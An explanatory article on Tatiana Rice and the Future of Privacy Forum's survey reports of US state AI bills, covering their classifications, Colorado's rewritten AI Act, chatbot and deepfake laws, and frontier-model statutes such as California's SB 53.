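# Tatiana Rice and the Future of Privacy Forum's Reports on US State AI Legislation

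## Tatiana Rice, the Future of Privacy Forum and the report series

Tatiana Rice is a lawyer who leads the US legislation team at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on data protection and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Since 2024, FPF has published a series of surveys of AI bills in US state legislatures. Rice is a named author of the two full reports in the series and the contact for the short preview that preceded each. The reports group bills by what they would regulate, compare how they define their terms, and track which ones become law. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the states write most of the country's AI-specific rules.

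### From biometrics to AI bills

Rice came to FPF from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. According to her FPF staff page, she led the firm's work on biometric compliance (the rules on collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data) and helped industry clients with privacy compliance, litigation and investigations. She has a law degree from Washington University and clerked for the Department of Justice and the federal district court in southern Illinois.

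Her earliest documented post at FPF was policy counsel. In that role she ran its biometrics work and analysed federal bills and agency rules, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile *Tatiana Rice, CIPP/E*. By the time she was senior counsel, she had filed comments with the Federal Trade Commission on a proposed privacy rule and testified to state legislatures on privacy bills, according to her biography on The Sedona Conference's *Tatiana Rice* page. She was deputy director for US legislation by September 2024, director of US AI legislation by February 2025 and senior director for US legislation by October 2025. As director of US AI legislation, she gave an online briefing, the Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation* (2025). Her newest post is the broadest, as the team she runs covers consumer privacy and young people's online safety as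 well as AI.

### Who belongs to FPF and who pays for it

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) brings companies, academics, advocates and officials together to discuss new uses of data. In her 2024 slides for FPF, *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, Rice listed its supporters as more than 220 member companies, 55 academics, 20 advocates and civil society groups, and five foundations. FPF now reports more than 230 member companies. Members get a network of privacy executives and a monthly call with speakers from government and regulatory agencies.

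The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) charges start-ups and non-profits $15,000 for its "supporter" tier. An apparently older FPF price list has that tier at $10,000 and a seat on the Advisory Board at $25,000, so the seat presumably costs more now. The board includes the chief privacy officer of the data broker Acxiom and a Carnegie Mellon professor of information technology and public policy. According to FPF's *Advisory Board* page, members serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse FPF's positions.

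In February 2025, FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said that over 90% of its funding came from the private sector, in a statement added to an earlier press release (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). FPF has also held grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. In an April letter, Senator Ted Cruz asked about both kinds of funding and how far they had influenced FPF's work in the states (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Polonetsky had already written that FPF neither sought nor received grants for its work on state legislation. If so, private money pays for FPF's analysis of bills that would mainly regulate private companies.

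As a safeguard, FPF "does not typically support or oppose particular bills", and its staff instead explain what a bill would do. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and FPF still takes part in the legislative process. Its staff testify at hearings and send comments to regulators (twice on Colorado's new rules for automated decisions), and until February 2025 FPF convened a working group of state lawmakers.

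### The documents in order

The series opened in July 2024 with the Future of Privacy Forum's *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a four-page preview with the same title as Rice's slides. It has no named author and lists Rice as the contact. Its main finding was that the most common kind of bill dealt with AI in "consequential decisions", meaning decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, education or health care. The preview appears to draw on the material described in the slides, which count about 112 relevant bills in some 33 states, 11 of which FPF picked as key.

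The full report, *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), followed in September and covered key bills that lawmakers had introduced in 2023 and 2024. Jordan Francis was then policy counsel on the legislation team, and Keir Lamont was its director. Most of the report's twenty pages analyze bills on consequential decisions, provision by provision (scope, discrimination, business duties, individual rights, enforcement). A short last part covers bills on generative AI and on very large models. A separate supplement contains tables of bills, definitions and sample wording.

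Rice and colleagues drew on the bills and on FPF's dealings with state policymakers. The outside readers who commented on the text were two people from Workday, which sells software for managing staff; one each from BSA (a trade group), Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology; and James Maroney, the Connecticut senator whose own AI bill the report discusses. FPF notes that commenting did not mean endorsing the report. Rice and colleagues present both the industry's case and that of civil rights groups on most contested points, but they also take positions. They call clearly defined roles "important for effective AI regulation" and say consistent definitions across states will be crucial for both business compliance and individual rights. These mild positions suit companies that operate in many states.

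In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum published a second preview, *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025). It again names no author and has Rice as the contact. The 2024 report had one dominant approach and some alternatives to it, but the preview sorted bills into four themes: particular uses of AI, particular technologies, legal liability, and government's own use of AI.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), the full report published that October, kept those four themes. Justine Gluck was a policy analyst at FPF and Beth Do a policy fellow; Rice is listed last. The report draws on 210 bills that could affect private companies and leaves out, among other things, criminal-law updates and bills that mention AI only in passing. The supplement defines each category and tabulates bills by outcome and by the sponsor's party. Gluck, not Rice, discussed the findings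 on a podcast from the law firm Hogan Lovells, *How U.S. states are shaping AI legislation*.

The latest document in the series is the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), a reference chart of laws from 2023 to 2025. FPF released it on 26 February 2026 with a covering post, *From Proposal to Passage* (2026). Neither lists Rice as an author. The post lists 27 enacted measures in 14 states, plus one federal law. The chart gives the sponsor, effective date and a short summary for each. It needs some care in use, because its overview has entries from 15 states, one more than in the post, and one of the 27 measures is a New York City ordinance. The chart also still gives 1 February 2026 as the effective date of Colorado's AI law, while the post gives 30 June.

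The chart also replaces the four themes with eleven subject headings, such as chatbots, health and employment. FPF has used three classifications in three years, so a reader cannot simply follow one category from document to document. It has since published a weekly tracker of a single subject, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### What Rice has said in her own name

Rice has little on record, and most of it describes legislation without judging it. She submitted testimony on Maroney's Connecticut bill in February 2024, as senior counsel, and that May she wrote FPF's post on the passage of Colorado's AI law. In the October 2024 press release on the lawmakers' working group, she praised the group's "mission of promoting the safe and equitable use of AI". This is about the closest she comes to stating her own aims, though she was describing the group's purpose.

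Cruz's letter makes a stronger claim about FPF, that it had advocated state laws on AI bias to prevent "catastrophic events". His footnote cites a panel talk by Rice, posted online in November 2024. Two quoted words in a critic's letter are weak evidence of what she argued in the talk.

Rice's most recent overview, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026* (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), is a set of slides for a twenty-minute talk with Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. They summed up the American situation as "Federal Talk, State Action". They described 2025 as a year of targeted measures and updates to existing laws, and 2026 as a year of sweeping approaches in a few areas, especially chatbots (five new state laws, with a sixth awaiting signature) and prices that sellers set from a customer's personal data. Their advice on Congress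 was "Don't count on a federal uniform standard." The slides do not show which speaker wrote which parts, so this forecast is attributed to both.

### Why the states are writing the rules

The forecast fits the record so far. Center Forward (2026) noted in April that Congress had studied AI closely for several years without enacting a comprehensive framework, and some states had stepped in. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan counted dozens of bills in Congress and very few laws. The one notable exception they name is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them.

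States also had their own reasons to act. Rice's 2024 slides list protecting personal data, preventing discrimination, and ensuring safety in settings such as hospitals and critical infrastructure. They add that clear rules may attract investment. The usual objection to state laws is that fifty legislatures will produce a patchwork that companies cannot comply with. Polonetsky shares that concern and gave it as a reason for lawmakers from different states to look for common ground.

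Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI before agreeing on a federal replacement. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025. That December, the White House issued an executive order aimed at pre-empting, or overriding, state laws, but Rice and Zweifel-Keegan point out that the order does not do so by itself. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States were still leading on AI regulation that September, according to News From The States' *States take the lead on regulating AI as federal action lags* (2026).

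### How a state bill becomes law

A member introduces the bill, a committee usually examines and amends it, and the full chamber votes. The other chamber then goes through the same steps (only Nebraska has a single chamber). Once both have passed the same final text, the bill is "enrolled" and goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, but this usually takes a larger majority than passing the bill did.

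Bills fail at every stage. In 2025 Connecticut's Senate passed a cut-down version of Maroney's bill, SB 2, but it never became law. Both chambers in Virginia passed HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it. In California the last stage is the governor's decision in early autumn, which was due by 30 September in 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers both the bills that became law and the ones he vetoed.

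In the October 2025 report, Gluck and colleagues call a bill "enacted" once both chambers have passed and enrolled it, whether or not the governor has signed it. Nine of the bills they counted as enacted were still awaiting a governor's decision. One of them, California's SB 53, on the most powerful AI models, became law. Another, California's SB 7, on employers' use of automated decisions, is absent from FPF's 2026 chart of enacted laws. The supplement confusingly lists the nine as "engrossed", a word that more often refers to a bill's text as passed by one chamber. It also lists draft rules from two privacy regulators, in California and New Jersey, under "enacted bills", although agencies write such rules under existing statutes and legislatures don't vote on them as bills.

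### Developers and deployers

Most of the bills in the 2024 report divide duties between the company that builds an AI system and the one that uses it. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

Rice and colleagues justify dividing duties between developers and deployers by what each can know. The developer decides what the system is for, gathers the data, and trains and tests the model, but often cannot see what happens after the sale because contracts, privacy law and security keep it out of the customer's systems. A deployer, such as a hospital screening applicants, sees the applicants and the results but may not know how the system was trained unless the developer explains. Both could therefore miss a discriminatory pattern. Bills require developers to test their systems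 and hand over documentation, and require deployers to notify the people affected and monitor the system in use. Deployers often also have to run a risk management programme.

FPF changed how it described the second role, the deployer. In the July 2024 preview, a deployer's tasks included managing "version control and rollbacks", which is what software engineers mean by deployment. By September, Rice and colleagues had defined deployers as those who use AI in the fields that a bill covers, such as employment or health care. This second sense is the one that matters in the bills, and it covers many organisations that employ no AI engineers.

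One company can be both developer and deployer, such as a bank that builds its own lending model. Under Colorado's 2024 law and many similar proposals, a deployer can also take on a developer's duties by substantially modifying a system it bought. Open-source models fit this scheme badly because anyone can download and alter them. The people involved may be numerous and impossible to identify, and some act as developer and deployer at once.

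## Bills on consequential decisions and algorithmic discrimination

Rice and colleagues found that the most common approach in 2024 was to regulate AI according to the decisions it influences. A chatbot and a scoring model fall under the same rules if both help decide who gets a mortgage. Most sponsors wanted to reduce discrimination in areas that civil rights law already covers. At least seven proposals that year used the term "high-risk AI system", and at least ten used "automated decision tool" or a similar term to mean largely the same thing.

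### What the bills cover

Sponsors have to decide what counts as AI, which decisions are consequential, how large a part the AI must play in them, who has duties, and what to exempt.

Drafters have the least trouble defining AI. Most use the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is very broad, so drafters have to narrow the bill's scope in its other provisions.

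Nearly every bill lists the same kinds of decision: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. California's AB 2930, a 2024 proposal, added utilities, criminal justice, adoption, reproductive services and voting. A bill that covers only the "provision or denial" of a loan would not apply to a bank that uses AI to charge some borrowers more, so AB 2930 and Colorado's 2024 AI Act also covered cost and terms. Lawmakers disagree about whether to include advertising, since software that shows a job advert mainly to men affects who applies but doesn't decide anything about an applicant. Some laws regulate a single sector instead, as New York City's Local Law 144 and Illinois's HB 3773 do for employment.

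The bills place duties on developers and deployers, with exemptions mostly of four kinds. Many bills exempt everyday tools such as calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters. Many also exempt organisations already regulated under sector-specific rules; Colorado's 2024 Act, for instance, exempted insurers that complied with a 2021 state law on predictive models. Other exemptions cover small businesses that use an off-the-shelf system as intended and do not train it on their own data, and activities in the public interest such as product recalls and research. Some lawmakers oppose the small-business exemption because they say civil rights laws contain none, though the main federal law on job discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 workers.

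### One hiring tool under three thresholds

Rice and colleagues call the AI's role in the decision the most debated question of the five. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks their CVs, and a recruiter looks through the ranking and picks ten to interview. Whether the law covers the software depends on which of three phrases the drafters chose.

The lowest threshold is "facilitating" a decision, which California's privacy agency used in an early draft of its rules on automated decisions. Software that ranks job applicants clearly facilitates a recruiter's choice, so the rules would apply however carefully she read the CVs. They might also apply to a program that only books the interviews. Industry objects that a threshold this low could cover scheduling tools, calculators and Excel spreadsheets, which have no significant effect on anyone.

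Connecticut's SB 2 introduced the term "substantial factor" in 2024, and Colorado adopted it. Under Colorado's definition, the system's output had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The ranking meets both conditions, since a recruiter is less likely to read the CV in 380th place. The word "capable" also helps the applicant, because an employer probably could not avoid the definition by showing that the recruiter had ignored the ranking on one occasion. The interview scheduler does not meet the definition.

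The answer is uncertain under "controlling factor", the highest threshold. California's AB 331 used the phrase in 2023 without defining it. The employer could argue that the software did not control the decision because the recruiter was free to choose anyone. An applicant could reply that a recruiter who always takes the top ten has handed the decision to the software. Civil rights groups object that a company could avoid the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

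The evidence Rice and colleagues cite for this objection is a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and others of New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The study checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 transparency notices. These low counts are consistent with the worry that employers will decide a narrow definition doesn't cover them, but also with many employers ignoring the law or not using such tools. New York's wording is also closer to "substantial factor", the middle threshold, than to "controlling factor", so any problem the study shows would apply more to the middle threshold.

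Neither side supported that middle threshold in 2024. Industry found it unclear, and civil society groups thought it protected people too little.

### A ban or a duty of care

Most of the leading bills define algorithmic discrimination as unlawful or unjustified differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. They usually exempt a company's bias testing of its own system and efforts to widen an applicant pool. The bills differ on what a company must do about such discrimination.

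Suppose an impact assessment finds that the CV software may rank women below equally qualified men. Under AB 2930, an assessment that identified "a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination" would bar the employer from using the tool and the vendor from supplying it. Colorado's 2024 Act would instead have required both to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, which they might have done by correcting the ranking and monitoring the results. A company that met the Act's other requirements also gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which a court would accept unless someone proved otherwise.

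Industry representatives generally prefer the duty of care. A flat ban is more likely to impose strict liability (liability without fault), whereas a duty of care lets a court consider the circumstances and industry standards. Consumer advocates worry that a duty of care departs from civil rights law.

The weakness of the ban in AB 2930 was that it depended on a company's own assessment, so a company that looked less carefully would have had fewer tools to stop using. Earlier drafts avoided this by banning tools that actually resulted in discrimination, which is closer to strict liability. The weakness of Colorado's presumption was that it favored companies with complete paperwork, though the state could still try to show that a company's care was poor.

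Bills also raise a dispute about disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice falls harder on one protected group. Existing law does not make such a result automatically unlawful, and a court must also consider, for example, whether the employer had a good reason for the practice. Rice and colleagues thought it unclear how the new provisions would fit with that analysis. They noted that federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates had all called disparate impact analysis a necessary part of preventing AI discrimination. It probably matters more for software than for human managers, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

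### Duties, rights and enforcement

The usual duties are to inform people, assess the system and manage its risks. In an impact assessment, the company records the system's purpose, risks, benefits and safeguards, and should then be able to decide whether to use it. In an audit, which is narrower, someone tests the system against particular measures, such as its accuracy or the share of each group that it selects.

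Rice and colleagues doubt that an audit is enough on its own, partly because auditors have no standard methods. Critics of New York's law say that it requires statistics that may be unreliable and may diverge from the "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate suggests disparate impact if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Many bills require risk management programmes, typically with a named person in charge and regular reviews. Whether a programme is reasonable depends on the company's size and on recognised guidance, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

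Individuals usually get notice that a system is in use. Under some of the bills, an applicant rejected with the help of CV software would also learn the main reason, how much the software contributed, what kinds of data it used, and where the data came from. She could also correct wrong data. Most bills give her either a right to appeal to a human or a right to opt out beforehand, but not both. Opting out spares her the automated decision, but she has to choose before she knows whether the software would have favoured her.

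Most bills leave enforcement to the state attorney general, who can demand impact assessments and other records, typically within 30 to 90 days. AB 2930 gave companies 45 days to fix a violation. Colorado's and Connecticut's texts gave developers an affirmative defence if they found a violation, cured it within 30 days and followed a recognised risk framework. Few lawmakers wanted to let individuals sue under the new laws. Civil rights groups consider the right to sue vital for accountability, while industry fears excessive litigation. Most bills still preserve the claims people can already bring under older laws.

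### Rules for government's own AI

Rice and colleagues found that states that regulate private companies' AI have typically regulated their own agencies' use of it first. Connecticut did so with SB 1103 in 2023, and Maryland's SB 818 and Virginia's SB 487 took the same approach in 2024. Agencies use AI for some of a state's most serious decisions, including those about welfare benefits and criminal justice.

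In 2025, Kentucky's SB 4, Texas's SB 1964 and Arkansas's HB 1958 applied Colorado's scheme of "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" to government, according to Gluck and colleagues. Utah and Montana also used some of Colorado's terms in laws that cover private companies, so Colorado's definitions spread much more widely than its duties.

Texas's HB 149 and Montana's HB 178 prohibit certain government uses of AI. These bans resemble the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which includes some kinds of social scoring. Republicans led both states at a time when critics were attacking broad bills on private companies as European-style regulation. Gluck and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may accept restrictions on the public sector that they would reject for business. This seems right, but another, simpler reason is that a state faces less opposition from industry when it restrains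 its own agencies. The rules can still affect companies, since vendors have to meet them to sell to government.

### Did states leave broad frameworks behind?

Gluck and colleagues concluded that in 2025 state lawmakers moved from sweeping frameworks towards narrower rules based on transparency. No state enacted a new standalone law on high-risk AI that year, which supports their conclusion, but the evidence from individual bills is more mixed.

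Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094, a broad framework. The veto shows that such a bill could not become law in Virginia in 2025, but it is poor evidence that legislators had lost interest in broad frameworks, since both chambers had voted for the bill. Connecticut's SB 2 fits that claim better. It began as a broad framework for high-risk AI, and the cut-down version that failed in 2025 consisted mostly of transparency rules.

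Meanwhile, states introduced broad duties through older laws. Connecticut's SB 1295 amended the state's privacy law. New Jersey's draft privacy rules would require companies to disclose what data they use for automated profiling, what decisions it supports, and whether they have evaluated it for accuracy or bias. Gluck and colleagues put Utah's SB 226 in the same group, though it narrowed an existing generative AI law to cover only high-risk dealings with consumers. Some of the privacy measures included impact assessments, which most new AI laws had dropped.

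California's final privacy rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover automated decisions on finance, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must give notice before using software to make these decisions, and in most cases must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the rules apply only where software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not cover the recruiter's CV software if she knows how to interpret the ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This test partly answers the objection that a human could simply rubber-stamp the software's output, because a nominal reviewer is not enough. Still, the final threshold is one of the highest, although the agency first proposed the lowest, "facilitate".

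### Colorado's law in 2026

Colorado's 2024 Act, the only broad framework of its kind to become law, never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged it in federal court under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, objecting particularly to its requirements on algorithmic discrimination. The US Justice Department moved to intervene in the suit, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

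A working group convened by Governor Jared Polis had by then spent about six months on a replacement. Its bill, SB 26-189, reached the Senate on 1 May, less than two weeks before the session ended, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. It repeals the 2024 text and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit might delay that date, while EPIC thought the rewrite might remove the provisions that some or all of xAI's claims challenged. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as 1 January.

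The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. A developer must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. A deployer must give notice before using the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the result, and must not simply default to the system's output.

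The law replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The text lists ranking as one way of doing so, so the law almost certainly covers the CV software. But in 2024 it was enough that the output could alter the outcome. Now that the output has to affect it, an employer can argue that a decision might fall outside the law if the recruiter ignored the ranking.

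Industry also won several of the exemptions it wanted. The text excludes calculators, routine scheduling, advertising, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. Its list of decisions omits legal services, which almost every bill in the 2024 report covered. But the text does not exempt small businesses or nonprofits.

Discrimination claims now fall under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. In a lawsuit under those laws over a decision that the technology materially influenced, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended, marketed or contracted for. Generally, neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties, with penalties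 of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it was knowing or repeated.

Observers disagree about how far Colorado has retreated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* (2026) called the rewrite "a fundamental shift in approach", from preventing discrimination to providing transparency. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) described it as a move from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes. That description is doubtful, because the 2024 Act already focused on decisions and discriminatory results. More usefully, Morrison Foerster (2026) noted that the law still applies broadly across consequential decisions.

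Colorado's law thus supports half of the 2025 claim. Its duties have become lighter and rest mostly on disclosure, as Gluck and colleagues would have expected. But its scope has not narrowed to a single sector or technology, and it includes a right to human review, which goes beyond disclosure. The state also removed the part specifically about preventing discrimination.

The argument over thresholds has moved to the attorney general's rules, which are due by 1 January 2027. An interim draft of 6 October included a presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute and to give companies at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other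 consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

Connecticut moved in a similar direction in 2026 with SB 5, another bill by Senator Maroney. Its rules on employment decisions require disclosure but no risk assessments, and do not mention algorithmic discrimination, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026). They cover systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027. Djuric (2026) points out in *Connecticut* that an employer still cannot escape liability for unlawful discrimination by blaming the software. The definition of a covered system uses both "substantial factor", the phrase Maroney's earlier bill introduced, and "materially influence".

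## Bills on disclosure, generative AI, chatbots and liability

The 2026 laws in Colorado and Connecticut rely heavily on telling people that software took part in a decision. Gluck and colleagues found the same preference for disclosure in 2025, in areas well beyond hiring and lending. Many of that year's laws require companies to disclose, for example, that a chatbot is not human or how a developer plans to prevent a catastrophe.

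### The four categories

Gluck and colleagues sort bills by their main focus. Use- or context-specific bills cover AI in a particular setting, such as health care or employment, or in consequential decisions generally. Technology-specific bills cover chatbots, generative AI (which produces text, images or sound), or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Liability and accountability bills determine who is legally responsible for harm, or protect companies that follow good practice. Government use and strategy bills cover government agencies' own AI.

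Of the bills that put duties directly on industry, about 42% addressed specific uses of AI, 29% specific technologies and 24% liability. Most of the rest were broad frameworks that covered several technologies.

In their supplement, Gluck and colleagues don't give disclosure its own category. They put general transparency rules under liability, labels on AI-generated content under generative AI, and notices from chatbots under chatbots, so their finding about disclosure applies across the categories.

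### How common disclosure was

Gluck and colleagues call disclosure to users the most common safeguard of 2025. They list eight enacted laws and regulations that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or are subject to its decisions.

The list needs correcting. Two entries were draft privacy rules, and California's SB 7 never became law. Two more entries, Nevada's AB 406 and California's AB 489, restrict what AI companies may offer or claim, and FPF's summaries of them mention no duty to notify anyone. The list also omits California's SB 243 on chatbots, Utah's SB 226, and Texas's SB 1188, which requires health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. After these corrections, at least six laws have a disclosure rule, probably more than share any other safeguard, so the finding still holds.

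Gluck and colleagues compare the trend with "notice and choice", a model in privacy law that goes back to the Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973. A company tells people what it does with their data, and they decide whether to accept it. Advocates have long objected that this puts the burden on consumers, while industry objects that requiring consent can delay harmless or useful work. Consumer and labour advocates still see a use for notices about AI, because people can better exercise their rights under civil rights and privacy law if they know a system is involved. Gluck and colleagues leave open whether the new notices will work better than privacy notices did.

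The value of a disclosure depends largely on what a person can do after reading it. An applicant who learns that software ranked her CV might ask for a correction or bring a discrimination claim. A teenager attached to a companion chatbot probably already knows that it is software, and a reminder gives him no new options.

### Four chatbot laws compared

Lawsuits helped put chatbots on the agenda. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot service, after her teenage son killed himself, allegedly with the chatbot's encouragement. By March 2026 plaintiffs, mostly parents, had filed 13 cases over self-harm and chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

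Seven chatbot bills passed at least one chamber in 2025. Gluck and colleagues counted five of them as enacted, compared with none signed in 2024. California's governor then vetoed one of the five, AB 1064, but FPF later added New Hampshire's HB 143, which kept its total at five. The other four laws differ in whom they cover and what they require.

| Law | Chatbots covered | When users get notice | Suicide protocol |
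|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | A notice for everyone; for minors, a reminder every three hours | Operators must publish one and refer users to crisis services |
| New York S-3008C | Companions that remember past sessions and ask unprompted questions about emotions | At the start, then at least every three hours | Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
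| Maine LD 1727 | Any software that simulates human conversation, in dealings with consumers | No set time, but the notice must be clear and conspicuous | None |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots | Before use, and whenever the user asks | No separate duty in FPF's summaries |

FPF's 2026 chart describes California's requirement for a reminder every three hours as covering all users, but Gluck and colleagues and FPF's later tracker limit it to minors. FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as the first of these laws with protections tailored to minors. SB 243 also lets injured people sue, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

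Suppose a clothing shop's online assistant remembers a customer and asks about her weekend. Maine's law covers the assistant but only requires the shop to make clear that the assistant isn't human. California's definition of a companion depends on what a system is capable of, so the assistant might qualify if the law did not exempt customer service tools. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when the conversation moves away from clothes. New York's definition depends on how the system behaves, and an assistant that remembers her and asks about her feelings comes close to meeting it. The proposed federal GUARD Act's definition depends on whether the company designed or marketed the system as a companion, which the shop did not.

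Zweifel-Keegan warned in 2026 that chatbots companies use to build brand loyalty could easily count as "companion" chatbots under the broader definitions. This matters less in Maine, where the requirements are light, than in states that combine a broad definition with a right to sue.

### One law in three categories

Utah's HB 452 is the hardest of the four to classify. Gluck and colleagues list it under health because it concerns mental health care, under chatbots because it covers that technology, and under liability because it gives companies an affirmative defence, which can protect a defendant from liability. To use this defence, a company must keep proper documentation and a detailed policy on safeguards. The law also bars companies from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, and from promoting products in a conversation without labelling the promotion as advertising.

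All three labels are accurate, which is a problem for a scheme meant to capture each bill's "primary focus". The categories describe where someone uses the AI, what kind of AI it is, and who is liable if it does harm, so a single law can fit all of them. They would work better as tags, with more than one allowed per law, because a law's listing in one category gives little indication of what else it does. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 chart lists HB 452 only under chatbots, which is tidier, but anyone looking under liability will miss the defence.

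### Labels, provenance and deepfakes

Most generative AI bills in 2025 were about marking synthetic content. Some would require a visible label telling viewers that an image came from AI. Others rely on provenance data, which is information attached to a file about how, when and with what tools someone made it. Provenance data helps platforms and investigators trace an image later, but most viewers need a tool to read it, and a screenshot can remove it. A visible label doesn't help if the person who made the image leaves it off.

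California's AB 853 requires large online platforms, from 2027, to let users see provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer an option to embed hidden disclosures in what people record.

Labelling was more prominent in the proposed generative AI bills than in the enacted ones. Gluck and colleagues counted three generative AI bills as enacted, of which only AB 853 deals with provenance. Arkansas's HB 1876 determines who owns AI-generated content. California's SB 11, which would have required a warning about the misuse of digital replicas of people, did not become law.

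Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, barely appear in FPF's survey because Gluck and colleagues exclude election bills and updates to criminal statutes. Legislators put many of their rules on fake campaign material and sexual images in such bills. According to the survey's supplement, the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI bills in 2025, of which about 16% concerned elections, criminal use or child sexual abuse material. That is nearly 170 bills, not all of them about deepfakes, compared with 210 in FPF's entire survey.

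Gluck and colleagues' list of enacted laws also omits some civil laws, including California's AB 621, which Center Forward describes as expanding civil remedies for deepfake pornography. They list New York's S-3008C as a chatbot law, although it also extends the state's ban on child pornography to AI-generated material. The survey therefore cannot show whether states did more about chatbots than about deepfakes. Legislators did remain active on deepfakes. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) included deepfake penalties among the topics of new or substantially updated laws in 13 states that spring.

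### Health care and frontier models

Most of the four health laws of 2025 restrict what AI may do or claim to be, so the group fits the disclosure trend poorly. Nevada's AB 406 bans AI systems designed to provide mental health care and limits licensed providers to using AI for administrative tasks. Illinois's HB 1806 restricts therapists to using AI for supporting tasks, such as preparing client records, and bans companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Texas's SB 1188 allows AI diagnosis if the practitioner reviews the records and tells the patient. California's AB 489 lets regulators act against AI systems that claim to be licensed professionals. A company could therefore offer a therapy chatbot in Utah with the right notices, but not in Nevada.

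Frontier-model laws address catastrophes rather than unfair decisions about individuals, and put duties on developers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and does not include whistleblower protections.

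Both laws are milder than California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Neither requires third-party audits or a way to shut a model down completely. Gluck and colleagues label both laws "strict liability" in their supplement. This is misleading because developers face fines for breaking the rules but are not automatically liable for harm their models cause.

Their comparison of the two laws is also out of date. The RAISE Act originally applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

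### Defences, sandboxes and the "right to compute"

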